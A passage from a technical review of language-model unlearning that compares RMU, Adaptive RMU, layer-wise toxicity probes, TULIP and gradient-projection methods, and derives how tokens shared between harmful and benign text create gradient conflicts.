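Training adapts the output matrix to the final hidden state. Using that matrix at layer 2 assumes that layer 2 encodes "wire" in the same direction as the last layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this a critical limitation of the logit lens, because intermediate states may be organised very differently from final ones. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers for a similar reason. Even where the lens works, it is biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically gives some tokens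 more probability than the final layer does, and that the kind of information it extracts varies across models and layers.

Training can adapt earlier layers to the output matrix, but apparently only to a limited extent. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) describes a T5-large model trained with a loss at each decoder layer. When all tokens exited after the first or second layer, the text had almost no overlap with the reference answers. One or two layers had probably not done enough computation for any readout to give a good answer.

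For unlearning, a poor readout makes the loss terms at early layers hard to interpret. The gradient of the cross-entropy at layer 2 moves the hidden state away from the output row for "wire". If layer 2 encodes the burglary instructions in another direction, this can leave them intact while disturbing whatever the layer represents along the output row. The disturbance may still help by accident, because it passes to every later layer. A high cross-entropy at layer 2 after unlearning is not evidence of removal, since it was probably high before.

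The tuned lens is meant to solve this by training a separate translation from each layer's hidden states into the final layer's format. A forget loss could use these translations, but they would have to stay accurate as the model changed. A loss on hidden states can avoid the output matrix, as RMU's does.

### One fixed layer: RMU and Adaptive RMU

RMU minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h^{(l)}(x_r) - h^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

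where $x_f$ and $x_r$ are forget and retain text, $u$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, $c$ sets how long the target vector is, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the retain term. The loss needs no answer tokens and no assumption about how layer $l$ encodes them. If it succeeds, the layers above receive nearly the same vector whatever the forget text was about.

Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, at each layer from 3 to 31 with $c$ fixed at 6.5. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP effectively at layers 3 to 10 but had little effect from layer 11 upwards.

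Huu-Tien and colleagues attribute this to the length of the hidden states, so it is not necessarily evidence that hazardous knowledge sits in the early layers. In the early layers, forget text produced states shorter than 6.5, which grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, the states were already longer than 6.5, their length did not change and the loss did not converge. A squared-distance loss could in principle also shrink long states. Perhaps it did not shrink them here because training changed only the loss layer and the two below it, which would have had to cancel much of what all the layers beneath them had contributed.

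A separate measurement also suggested that deeper layers need a larger $c$. Huu-Tien and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average hidden state of the forget text and recorded the relative change in the output of later layers. The change was smaller in deeper layers, so a disturbance there has to be larger to have the same effect. However, at a given layer, a larger $c$ not only lowered WMDP accuracy faster and further but also significantly reduced MMLU accuracy.

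Adaptive RMU modifies RMU by replacing $c$ with $\beta\,\|h^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(x_f)\|$, a multiple of the norm of the same text's hidden state in the original model. With $\beta = 5$, unlearning worked at most layers. Average accuracy was lower than with RMU by 13.1% on biology and 3.6% on computer security for layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6% and 9.6% for layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, where RMU already worked well, biology accuracy fell from 63.7% in the original model to 28.8% with RMU and 23.7% with Adaptive RMU. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.8% with RMU and 55.0% with Adaptive RMU, so part of the extra forgetting came with a loss of general ability.

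RMU thus appeared to work best at early layers mostly because of the scale of its target vector. Other losses work best at other depths. ReVa, the method that *Unlearners Can Lie* proposes, worked best on Zephyr at layer 18, although the comparison covered only four layers, all in the middle or later part of the network. The layer where one loss works best is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores the content.

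### Several layers, each with its own toxicity direction

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that the right loss depends on what the model is meant to unlearn. They used a variant of RMU for hazardous knowledge. For toxic language, an RMU-style loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a loss they designed to apply at several layers reduced it by 6–24%.

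Atil and colleagues first trained a logistic-regression probe at each of several layers of the original model to recognise toxic text from the hidden state at the text's last token. The probe's weight vector $r^{(l)}$ serves as the toxicity direction at layer $l$. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, with the lowest values in the early layers and higher ones near the output. They conclude that the representation of toxicity rotates as text passes through the network. Some of the difference may come from the probes instead, because many directions can separate toxic from non-toxic text and two probes may learn different ones.

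The forget loss makes toxic text orthogonal to each layer's own direction:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\sum_{l\in S}\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{last}}(x_f)\cdot r^{(l)}\big)^2$$

Here $h^{(l)}_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last token. Once a term reaches zero, the original probe for that layer can no longer classify the text as toxic. The set $S$ contained nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. The retain loss kept the hidden states of Wikipedia text pointing in their original directions.

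To compare methods, Atil and colleagues multiply one minus the toxicity of the model's output by its MMLU accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43. The gains for Mistral-7B (0.32 to 0.34), Qwen2.5-7B (0.43 to 0.45) and Olmo3-7B (0.32 to 0.35) were much smaller and are hard to tell from noise without a spread over repeated runs. RMU left all four models at or slightly below their starting scores.

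An ablation on Llama supports applying the loss at several layers. With one or two layers, toxicity stayed near its original level, while groups of three or more reduced it further on average. Toxicity did not fall steadily as layers were added, and results varied widely among groups of the same size. Middle and later layers were the most useful. Atil and colleagues call the layers in these groups "updated layers", so the ablation may have varied the number of trainable layers as well as the number of layers where the loss was applied, in which case it cannot show which of the two mattered.

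The loss did not fall at every layer either. In Llama it rose at the earlier layers while falling at the middle and late ones. In Olmo it rose sharply at the late layers, and in Qwen it passed 80 at some of them. This is probably partly because the loss does not correct for the length of the hidden states. Doubling a state's length quadruples its term, and Huu-Tien and colleagues measured longer states at deeper layers, so late layers probably dominate the sum. Toxic output fell even in models where some layers had become more aligned with their toxicity direction, or more strongly opposed to it, so an average over layers can hide changes at individual layers.

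The approach avoids the output matrix but relies on one linear probe per layer. A hidden state orthogonal to that probe's direction may still encode toxicity along another direction. Atil and colleagues' main tests measured the toxicity of generated text and accuracy on MMLU, neither of which would detect this remaining information.

### A layer chosen for each token: TULIP

TULIP, the method of Kim and colleagues, applies its loss at the boundary where each answer token has formed. Their transplant experiment found that boundary with an oracle model that had never seen the forget set. In practice nobody has such a model, since unlearning would then be unnecessary, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens:

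$$\hat{\ell} = \min\big\{l : \text{the top token of } W\phi(h^{(k)}) \text{ is } y \text{ for every } k \ge l\big\}$$

For "wire", the boundary is the first layer at which the logit lens ranks "wire" first and continues to do so at every later layer. If the model does not rank the token first at the final layer, the rule finds no boundary. This hardly matters on TOFU, where the model has learned the answers, but ordinary documents contain many words that a model would not rank first.

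At the boundary, TULIP minimises the squared cosine between the normalised hidden state and the token's row $w_y$ of the output matrix:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\phi(h^{(\hat{\ell})})\cdot w_y}{\|\phi(h^{(\hat{\ell})})\|\,\|w_y\|}\right)^2\right]$$

At zero, the hidden state neither promotes nor suppresses the token, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing the token's logit down. Dividing by the two lengths also stops long hidden states from dominating the loss.

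Because boundaries vary, a layer in which one answer is still forming may already be reading out another. Kim and colleagues therefore protect the retain set at every layer:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\big\|h^{(l)}(x_r) - h^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\big\|^2\right]$$

The full objective is $\lambda L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$. TULIP is thus layer-wise on the retain side and, by the same count as before, layer $k$ receives $N-k+1$ retain terms.

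Kim and colleagues compared TULIP with five methods on TOFU and PISTOL. PISTOL contains 400 questions about invented contracts, and the model must forget the 20 about one contract. One of the five methods, LUNAR, works at a single fixed layer and moves the activations of forget text towards those of questions the model declines to answer. Forget quality is the p-value described for TOFU. Utility here measures how much of the reference answers' wording the model reproduces on material it should keep. The table compares TULIP with whichever other method had the best forget quality, and gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

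| Test and model | TULIP: forget quality | TULIP: utility | Best other: forget quality | Best other: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1%, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.00 | SimNPO, 0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
| TOFU 5%, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | LUNAR, 0.54 ± 0.41 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | LUNAR, 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
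| TOFU 1%, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.00 | LUNAR, 0.64 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| TOFU 5%, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.42 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | RMU, 0.39 ± 0.00 | 0.82 ± 0.00 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.00 | LUNAR, 0.37 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| TOFU 1%, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.00 | LUNAR, 0.44 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.01 |
| TOFU 5%, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.00 | RMU, 0.36 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
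| TOFU 10%, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.00 | LUNAR, 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
| PISTOL, Llama-2-7B | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | SimNPO, 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
| PISTOL, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.87 ± 0.00 | RMU, 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.91 ± 0.00 |
| PISTOL, Qwen3-4B | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.91 ± 0.00 | GradDiff, 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.81 ± 0.00 |

TULIP's lead is clearest when the 8-billion-parameter model has to forget 10% of TOFU. It has no lead in two rows, and in several others the difference is about the size of the spread. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings by forget performance on the first of the three runs and then included that run in the average, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

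On WMDP, TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on computer security from 42.7% to 26.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.5%. In the biology run, it lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 52.8%. These figures have no reported measure of spread. SimNPO lowered computer security accuracy to 26.8%, a difference from TULIP of about two questions out of 1,987, but its MMLU accuracy was lower, at 56.3%. TULIP's lead was larger on biology, where the next-best method, RMU, lowered accuracy to 45.2%.

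But that RMU figure looks weak beside the 28.8% that Huu-Tien and colleagues obtained with RMU at layer 7 of the same model. Kim and colleagues report searching layers 20 to 25 for RMU on WMDP, with $c$ between 2 and 7, and Huu-Tien and colleagues had found RMU ineffective at those depths with $c$ at 6.5. The two experiments also used different retain text, and Kim and colleagues took theirs from the same subjects as the forget text, which makes selective forgetting harder. Still, TULIP's advantage over a well-chosen fixed layer on WMDP is uncertain.

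Their ablations, on the 5% TOFU split with the 8-billion-parameter model, test the choice of layer more directly. Applying TULIP's forget loss at one fixed layer for all tokens kept utility stable across most depths, but no fixed layer matched the forget quality of choosing a layer for each token. Applying the loss at each token's estimated boundary gave better forgetting than applying it a set number of layers earlier or later. All of these results come from a single run.

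The best fixed layer was close to the second-to-last, which seems odd if late layers only read out the answer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how far the gradient reaches, since a loss at a later layer changes more layers and so covers more tokens' boundaries. The gradient count is consistent with this explanation. The fixed-layer comparison therefore varies both where the loss is applied and how many layers training can change.

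They then moved other methods' losses to TULIP's per-token layer, again in a single run:

| Method | Utility, original | Utility, per-token layer | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, per-token layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |

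GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO normally compute their loss at the output. Moving the loss down keeps it from changing the layers above the boundary, and the higher utility that results is the strongest evidence that changing late layers does harm. The evidence for better forgetting is weaker. NPO's forget quality varied by 0.17 between runs in the main experiment, about as much as its gain here, and GradDiff still fell far short of the 0.05 threshold. TULIP's own loss scored 0.997 in the same run, so the form of the loss mattered a good deal, as well as the layer.

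### Whether late layers need a loss of their own

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, attribute RepNoise's resistance to harmful fine-tuning to its "depth", the degree to which it removes harmful information across all layers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, repeats this explanation and adds that removal has to begin in the lower layers. It also notes that training layer by layer takes considerably more computation than lighter defences. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, want unlearning to preserve the late layers' general ability to read out answers.

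Both approaches act mostly on the early layers. In TULIP, a token's forget loss reaches only the layers up to its boundary, so the number of tokens acting on a layer never increases with depth. Under the layer-wise objective, the last layers also receive the fewest loss terms. The approaches differ mainly in how they treat loss terms above the boundary. These terms usefully act on the layers where the answer forms, but they also act on the layers that read it out, which may damage unrelated text. They add little if training has fully removed the answer at the boundary, but if later layers can reconstruct it from what remains, only these terms reflect the reconstruction. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results of a loss placed too early to the ability of later layers to recover the answer.

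The logit lens may also miss content below the boundary. In tests, it was better at locating the boundary found with the oracle than the tuned lens and a newer trained alternative. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the trained lenses do worse because they predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. If so, earlier states already contain enough information for a trained readout to produce the answer, and an attacker with the weights can train one. TULIP also changes the layers below the boundary, but its forget loss doesn't measure whether such a readout would still work on them.

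The unlearning targets also differ. TULIP's main tests concern facts such as an author's name, where a single token carries the answer and a boundary is easy to define. Toxicity and harmful compliance can be worded in many ways, so there is no single token to follow, and Atil and colleagues found signs of toxicity at many depths. Choosing a layer for each token may suit facts, while behaviours may need a loss at several layers, but WMDP does not clearly belong to either group.

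Existing experiments do not settle the matter. Kim and colleagues' ablations include no run with the forget loss at all layers. Their robustness tests cover reworded questions and reduced numerical precision. TULIP kept a forget quality of 0.81 ± 0.13 on reworded questions, and scored 0.92 ± 0.04 with 8-bit weights but only 0.30 ± 0.12 with 4-bit weights. They did not test fine-tuning, the attack RepNoise was built to resist. A direct comparison would train the same model with TULIP's loss at the boundary, at every layer, and at every layer with the late layers' weights frozen, and then measure relearning. In the frozen version, a loss near the output would change the layers where the answer forms but not the layers that read it out.

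## How tokens shared by harmful and benign text set gradients against each other

A forget loss acts at particular token positions as well as particular layers, and many positions in a harmful answer hold words that also occur in harmless text. The house-breaking answer and the refusal both open with "You should", and this overlap is one source of gradient conflict. For the output matrix, a short calculation shows when two tokens interfere in this way and how strongly.

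### The inner product of two tokens' gradients

Let $h_i$ be the final hidden state, after normalisation, from which the model predicts token $y_i$. The model's probabilities at that position form a vector $p_i$, and $e_{y_i}$ is the vector with a 1 in the entry for $y_i$ and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the error vector $a_i = p_i - e_{y_i}$. The logits are $Wh_i$, so the chain rule gives the gradient for the output matrix as an outer product:

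$$\nabla_W c_i = a_i h_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying two such matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product:

$$\langle \nabla_W c_i, \nabla_W c_j\rangle = (a_i\cdot a_j)(h_i\cdot h_j)$$

If the product is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on one token also lowers the loss on the other. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the forget token's gradient, so a positive product between a forget token and a retain token becomes a gradient conflict. In the lower layers, each position contributes a term of the same form to a weight matrix's gradient, with the matrix's input in place of $h_i$ and the error passed back from later layers in place of $a_i$.

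### Shared prompts, shared openings and repeated words

Because no hidden state depends on later tokens, two texts with the same prompt have the same hidden states throughout the prompt. If a method counts the prompt tokens in both losses, their error vectors are also the same. For those tokens, ascent with weight $\lambda$ then produces exactly $-\lambda$ times the retain gradient, so the cosine between the two gradients is $-1$. Giving the prompt tokens zero weight removes these terms.

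An identical opening of the answer has the same effect. The model predicts "You" from the last prompt position and "should" from the position of "You", and at both positions the hidden state and the target are the same in the harmful answer and the refusal. The state at "should" is also the same in both, but the targets are now "cut" and "not". The similarity between the two error vectors is

$$a_{\text{cut}}\cdot a_{\text{not}} = \sum_v p(v)^2 - p(\text{cut}) - p(\text{not})$$

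If "not" has a probability of 0.5 and "cut" 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over many words, the similarity is about $-0.34$, so ascent on "cut" and descent on "not" reinforce each other. They can still conflict if both words have low probability. If "call" has a probability of 0.8 and "not" and "cut" have 0.05 each, the similarity is at least 0.54. Ascent on "cut" raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so it mostly raises the logit of "call", while descent on the retain loss for "not" lowers it.

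When the retain set is unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles, the usual overlap is the same word in different contexts. For two positions with the same target $y$, the error similarity is

$$a_i\cdot a_j = \big(1-p_i(y)\big)\big(1-p_j(y)\big) + \sum_{v\ne y} p_i(v)\,p_j(v)$$

which is never negative. The hidden states then decide whether there is a conflict. They are rarely identical, but their inner products are usually positive. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of paired answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found positive inner products in over 99% of comparisons between hidden states from different answers. Some conflict over common words is therefore likely even without a shared prompt.

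Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.9 in a retained sentence and 0.6 in the harmful answer. The derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is $-0.1$ under the retain loss and $+0.4$ under ascent with $\lambda = 1$. If the two hidden states have length 1 and cosine similarity $s$, a combined step on the output matrix changes the logit of "the" in the retained sentence in proportion to $0.1 - 0.4s$, so the logit falls whenever $s$ is above 0.25. Weighting the two losses equally does not prevent this, because the retain loss has only a small gradient where the model is already confident.

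### When opposite gradients cancel

Suppose the model gives "should" a probability of 0.6 after the prompt and "You". The retain loss contributes $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ to the gradient for the logit of "should", so a descent step raises that logit. Ascent with weight $\lambda$ contributes $+0.4\lambda$, and the total is

$$0.4\,(\lambda - 1)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the two contributions cancel, as do all the other entries of the error vector, so these two losses produce no gradient for the output matrix or any lower layer. At $\lambda = 2$ the total is $+0.4$, and training makes "should" less likely. If a single other word holds the remaining probability, a step of size 1 on the logits lowers the logit of "should" by 0.4 and raises the other word's by 0.4. The probability of "should" falls from 0.60 to about 0.40. The derivative with respect to its logit then grows to about 0.6, so the next step lowers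 the probability further.

Exact cancellation is equivalent to leaving the token out of both losses, which is harmless in itself. However, the retain loss on this refusal then no longer corrects the changes that gradients from other tokens make to the prediction of "should". Masking the token only in the forget loss avoids this problem because it keeps the $-0.4$ from the retain loss.

Cancellation also fails easily. If each loss averages over its own answer, each token has a weight of $\lambda/6$ in the six-word harmful answer and $1/5$ in the five-word refusal, so the weights are equal only when $\lambda = 1.2$. If the two answers fall in different batches, the first step changes the probability before the second gradient is computed, so the second step does not exactly undo the first. With NPO, the two gradients may cancel at the start, but the ascent gradient fades as the whole harmful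 answer becomes improbable, and the retain gradient is then larger.

A KL retain loss does not cancel ascent at the start at all. Its gradient is zero while the model still equals the original, so the first ascent step lowers "should" unopposed. If the KL divergence weights tokens by the original model's probabilities, its logit gradient is $p - 0.6$. The two losses balance where

$$p = \frac{0.6-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

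With $\lambda = 0.2$, the probability of "should" settles at 0.5. When $\lambda$ is 0.6 or higher, the losses don't balance at any positive probability, and the probability of "should" falls towards zero.

A layer-wise forget loss also breaks the cancellation if the retain loss acts only at the output. The shared opening has identical hidden states at every layer, but the retain loss has a matching term only for the last one. In a 32-layer model, the ascent terms from the other 31 layers have no direct counterpart. The retain loss still produces gradients in those layers, but they do not exactly cancel the ascent terms. There is therefore more reason to leave shared tokens out of the layer-wise loss in a method such as RepNoise.

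### Why a masked token can still change

Masking the loss on "should" removes the direct pressure against that word, but gradients from later words still reach the hidden state that predicts it. Let $\ell_{t+1}$ be the output loss on the token that follows position $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ its token weight. The gradient at an intermediate hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial h_j^{(k)}} \propto \sum_{t\ge j} w_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial \ell_{t+1}}{\partial h_j^{(k)}}$$

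Setting $w_{j+1}$ to zero removes only the term with $t = j$. When the model predicts "wire", attention at the position of "alarm" uses vectors computed from the hidden states at "You" and "should". Ascent on "wire" can make the word less likely by changing those earlier states. The refusal shares those states, so the same weight changes alter it too.

The state at "should" is even more exposed to these gradients, because the model predicts the first unmasked word, "cut", directly from it. Only the final hidden state at a fully masked position receives none of them, because there is no later layer in which another position could attend to it. Even if a method blocked the gradients that pass through attention into masked positions, the gradients from "alarm" and "wire" would still change the weights, which the model also uses to process "You" and "should".

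Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, unlearned 5% of TOFU with NPO, first on whole answers and then only on the words that ChatGPT-4 had marked as unwanted. Whole-answer NPO lowered model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Utility fell less with the restricted version, but still by 74%. The loss on the remaining general words rose during training, although the forget loss did not include them.

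Adding ordinary cross-entropy on the general words kept their loss low. Utility then declined much more slowly, with about the same forget quality. This amounts to giving shared words a negative weight in the forget loss instead of zero. The experiment does not show how much of the original damage came through attention and how much through the shared weights. Some general words also follow an unwanted word in the answer, so their loss may rise because the model now represents the unwanted word differently.

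### Overlapping answers in preference training

Researchers have studied the same kind of conflict more closely in DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For a single pair, DPO's gradient points in the same direction as ordinary training on the preferred answer combined with ascent on the rejected answer at $\lambda = 1$. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ on a combined objective with weight $\lambda$ changes them by about

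$$\Delta \log p(y^+) \approx \eta\big(\|g_+\|^2 - \lambda\langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log p(y^-) \approx \eta\big(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \lambda\|g_-\|^2\big)$$

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive these relations for DPO and related losses, and call the dependence of each answer's likelihood on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". In unlearning terms, the forget gradient is $g_-$ and the retain gradient is $-g_+$, so they conflict when $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ is positive. The conflict makes the preferred answer less likely only when $\lambda\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a small step cannot make the preferred answer less likely and the rejected answer more likely at the same time. If $\lambda$ equals $\|g_+\|/\|g_-\|$, it does neither, so one of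 their proposed remedies is to divide each gradient by its length.

They then analyse two answers that differ by one word in the middle, using a simplified model that trains the logits directly. The probabilities of the words before the difference do not change, because their gradients cancel. At the differing position, the preferred word becomes more likely. The identical words after it become less likely in the preferred answer, assuming the model predicts each of them more confidently there than in the rejected answer. This matches the example of "the" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with the two contexts treated as if they shared one set of logits.

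To test these predictions, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred and rejected answers were either single words ("Positive" and "Negative") or sentences that differed only in that word. Training made the preferred answer more likely only in the single-word case. When the answers shared an ending, the preferred answer became less likely, and it fell further when the ending was longer. Compared token by token, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine similarity, while those for the identical words had high positive similarities, some close to 1.

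The experiment supports the idea that shared words create the conflict, since the length of the shared ending changed while the differing word stayed the same. It does not fully support the formula, because the preferred answer's probability fell even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. They also propose a loss that learns which tokens to contrast and leaves out the rest.

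Razin and colleagues show that training can make a preferred word less likely even when the preferred and rejected responses share no words. They call this effect likelihood displacement. In each run, they trained the model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one preferred and one rejected word as the responses. Each probability in the table is an average over ten runs with different prompts, and the fall is the largest during training.

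| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Included variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

With one-word answers, both predictions come from the same hidden state. If only the output matrix could change, Yuan and colleagues' analysis predicts that the preferred word would gain, at least when the model starts out equally unsure among several words. Training also changes the hidden state, however. It moves the state along $w_+ - w_-$, the difference between the two words' rows of the output matrix, and this changes the logit of any word $v$ in proportion to

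$$w_v\cdot(w_+ - w_-)$$

The rows for "No" and "Never" may have much in common. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share, and the remainder can point towards the row for "Yes". Yuan and colleagues found no fall in their own single-word test, but they used a different model and a pair of opposites. A token mask cannot prevent this kind of interference, because "No" and "Never" are different tokens.

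For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the hidden states, called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_+$ is the sum of the final hidden states that predict the preferred answer, and $H_-$ the same for the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_+\cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$$

For the output matrix, the CHES score resembles $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_+\|^2$ with every similarity between error vectors set to 1. In one experiment, the answer pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by CHES, and a separate model was trained on each of five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred answers fell in probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these falls. Counting shared words can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the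 conflict between two answers. CHES has its own bias, since it tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer.

The same effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues generated two answers per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from Gemma-2B-IT, and trained each model to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of a refusal.

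Unlearning with paired responses avoids part of this problem by pairing a harmful answer with a harmless one. Such pairs tended to have lower length-adjusted scores than pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers. Unlearning also has a retain loss, while DPO only rewards a difference between two probabilities. Adding a similar loss term to DPO prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates more.

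### Editing the gradient instead of choosing tokens

Another remedy leaves every token in the forget loss and removes the conflict from the gradient before updating the weights. PCGrad, a 2020 technique for training one model on several tasks, does this by projection. If the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$ have a negative inner product, it replaces $g_f$ with

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

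The projected gradient is at right angles to the retain gradient, so a small enough step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged. If the two gradients don't conflict, $g_f$ stays the same. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to all the weights of a language model at once. One batch gives only a noisy estimate of the retain gradient, so *GRU* uses a moving average over recent batches. It also limits the length of the projected gradient.

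When harmful and benign text have an identical opening, the forget gradient from that opening is exactly $-\lambda$ times the retain gradient, and projection removes all of it whatever the value of $\lambda$. But the forget gradient of a real batch sums contributions from many tokens, and projection only keeps the total retain loss from rising, so the loss on an individual token can still rise. Suppose a small network has one weight that makes "should" more likely and another that makes "wire" more likely. Let the retain gradient be $(-0.4,\ 0.1)$ and the forget gradient $(0.8,\ 0.5)$. The projected forget gradient is about $(0.16,\ 0.66)$. Its first entry is still positive, so a descent step makes "should" less likely, and the change to the other weight offsets the resulting increase in retain loss.

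Rules that compare the two gradients weight by weight avoid this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, propose SAGO, which uses the forget gradient for a weight if its sign agrees with that of the retain gradient, and the retain gradient if the signs differ. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, set the forget gradient to zero wherever the signs differ and make a separate retain update, a rule that they call Disruption Masking. With equal weights and no averaging over batches, the combined gradients in the example are:

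| Rule | Weight for "should" | Weight for "wire" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Projection, then adding the retain gradient | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| SAGO | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Disruption Masking, then adding the retain gradient | −0.40 | 0.60 |

A negative value makes the word more likely and a positive value makes it less likely. Only the plain sum makes "should" less likely.

Wang and colleagues compared five objectives on TOFU with and without GRU, and report that GRU improved forget quality and utility for all five. For gradient ascent on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, the logarithm of forget quality rose from $-16.93$ to $-3.52$. A perfect score would be zero, and $-3.52$ still corresponds to a forget quality below the 0.05 threshold, whether the logarithm is natural or base 10. GRU also kept the retain loss and the cosine between forget and retain gradients stable during training,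 whereas without it the loss rose and the cosine fell sharply.

Projection leaves no gradient to train on when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues prove, under standard smoothness assumptions, that training converges either to a local optimum of the forget objective or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, and they suggest drawing another batch in the second case. Harmful answers and refusals with long identical openings would bring the gradients closer to exact opposition.

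Xiao and colleagues measured much milder conflict on WMDP's computer-security task, averaged over 100 steps. The cosine was $-0.40$ with a plain sum, $-0.52$ with their version of PCGrad and $-0.35$ with SAGO. At $-0.52$, a single projection over all weights would keep about 85% of the forget gradient's length. Their retain set was Wikipedia text, which shares no prompt or opening with the forget set. They did not measure how much of the conflict came from shared words.

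Their version of PCGrad projects each module's gradient separately. On WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B and measured accuracy on hazardous questions and on MMLU. On RWKU, they made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 famous people at once, then measured how much of the correct wording it still produced in answers about those people and about closely related subjects. Each cell gives the forget score, where lower is better, and then the retention score.

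| Test and forget loss | Original | Plain sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, gradient ascent | 64.4 / 59.8 | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
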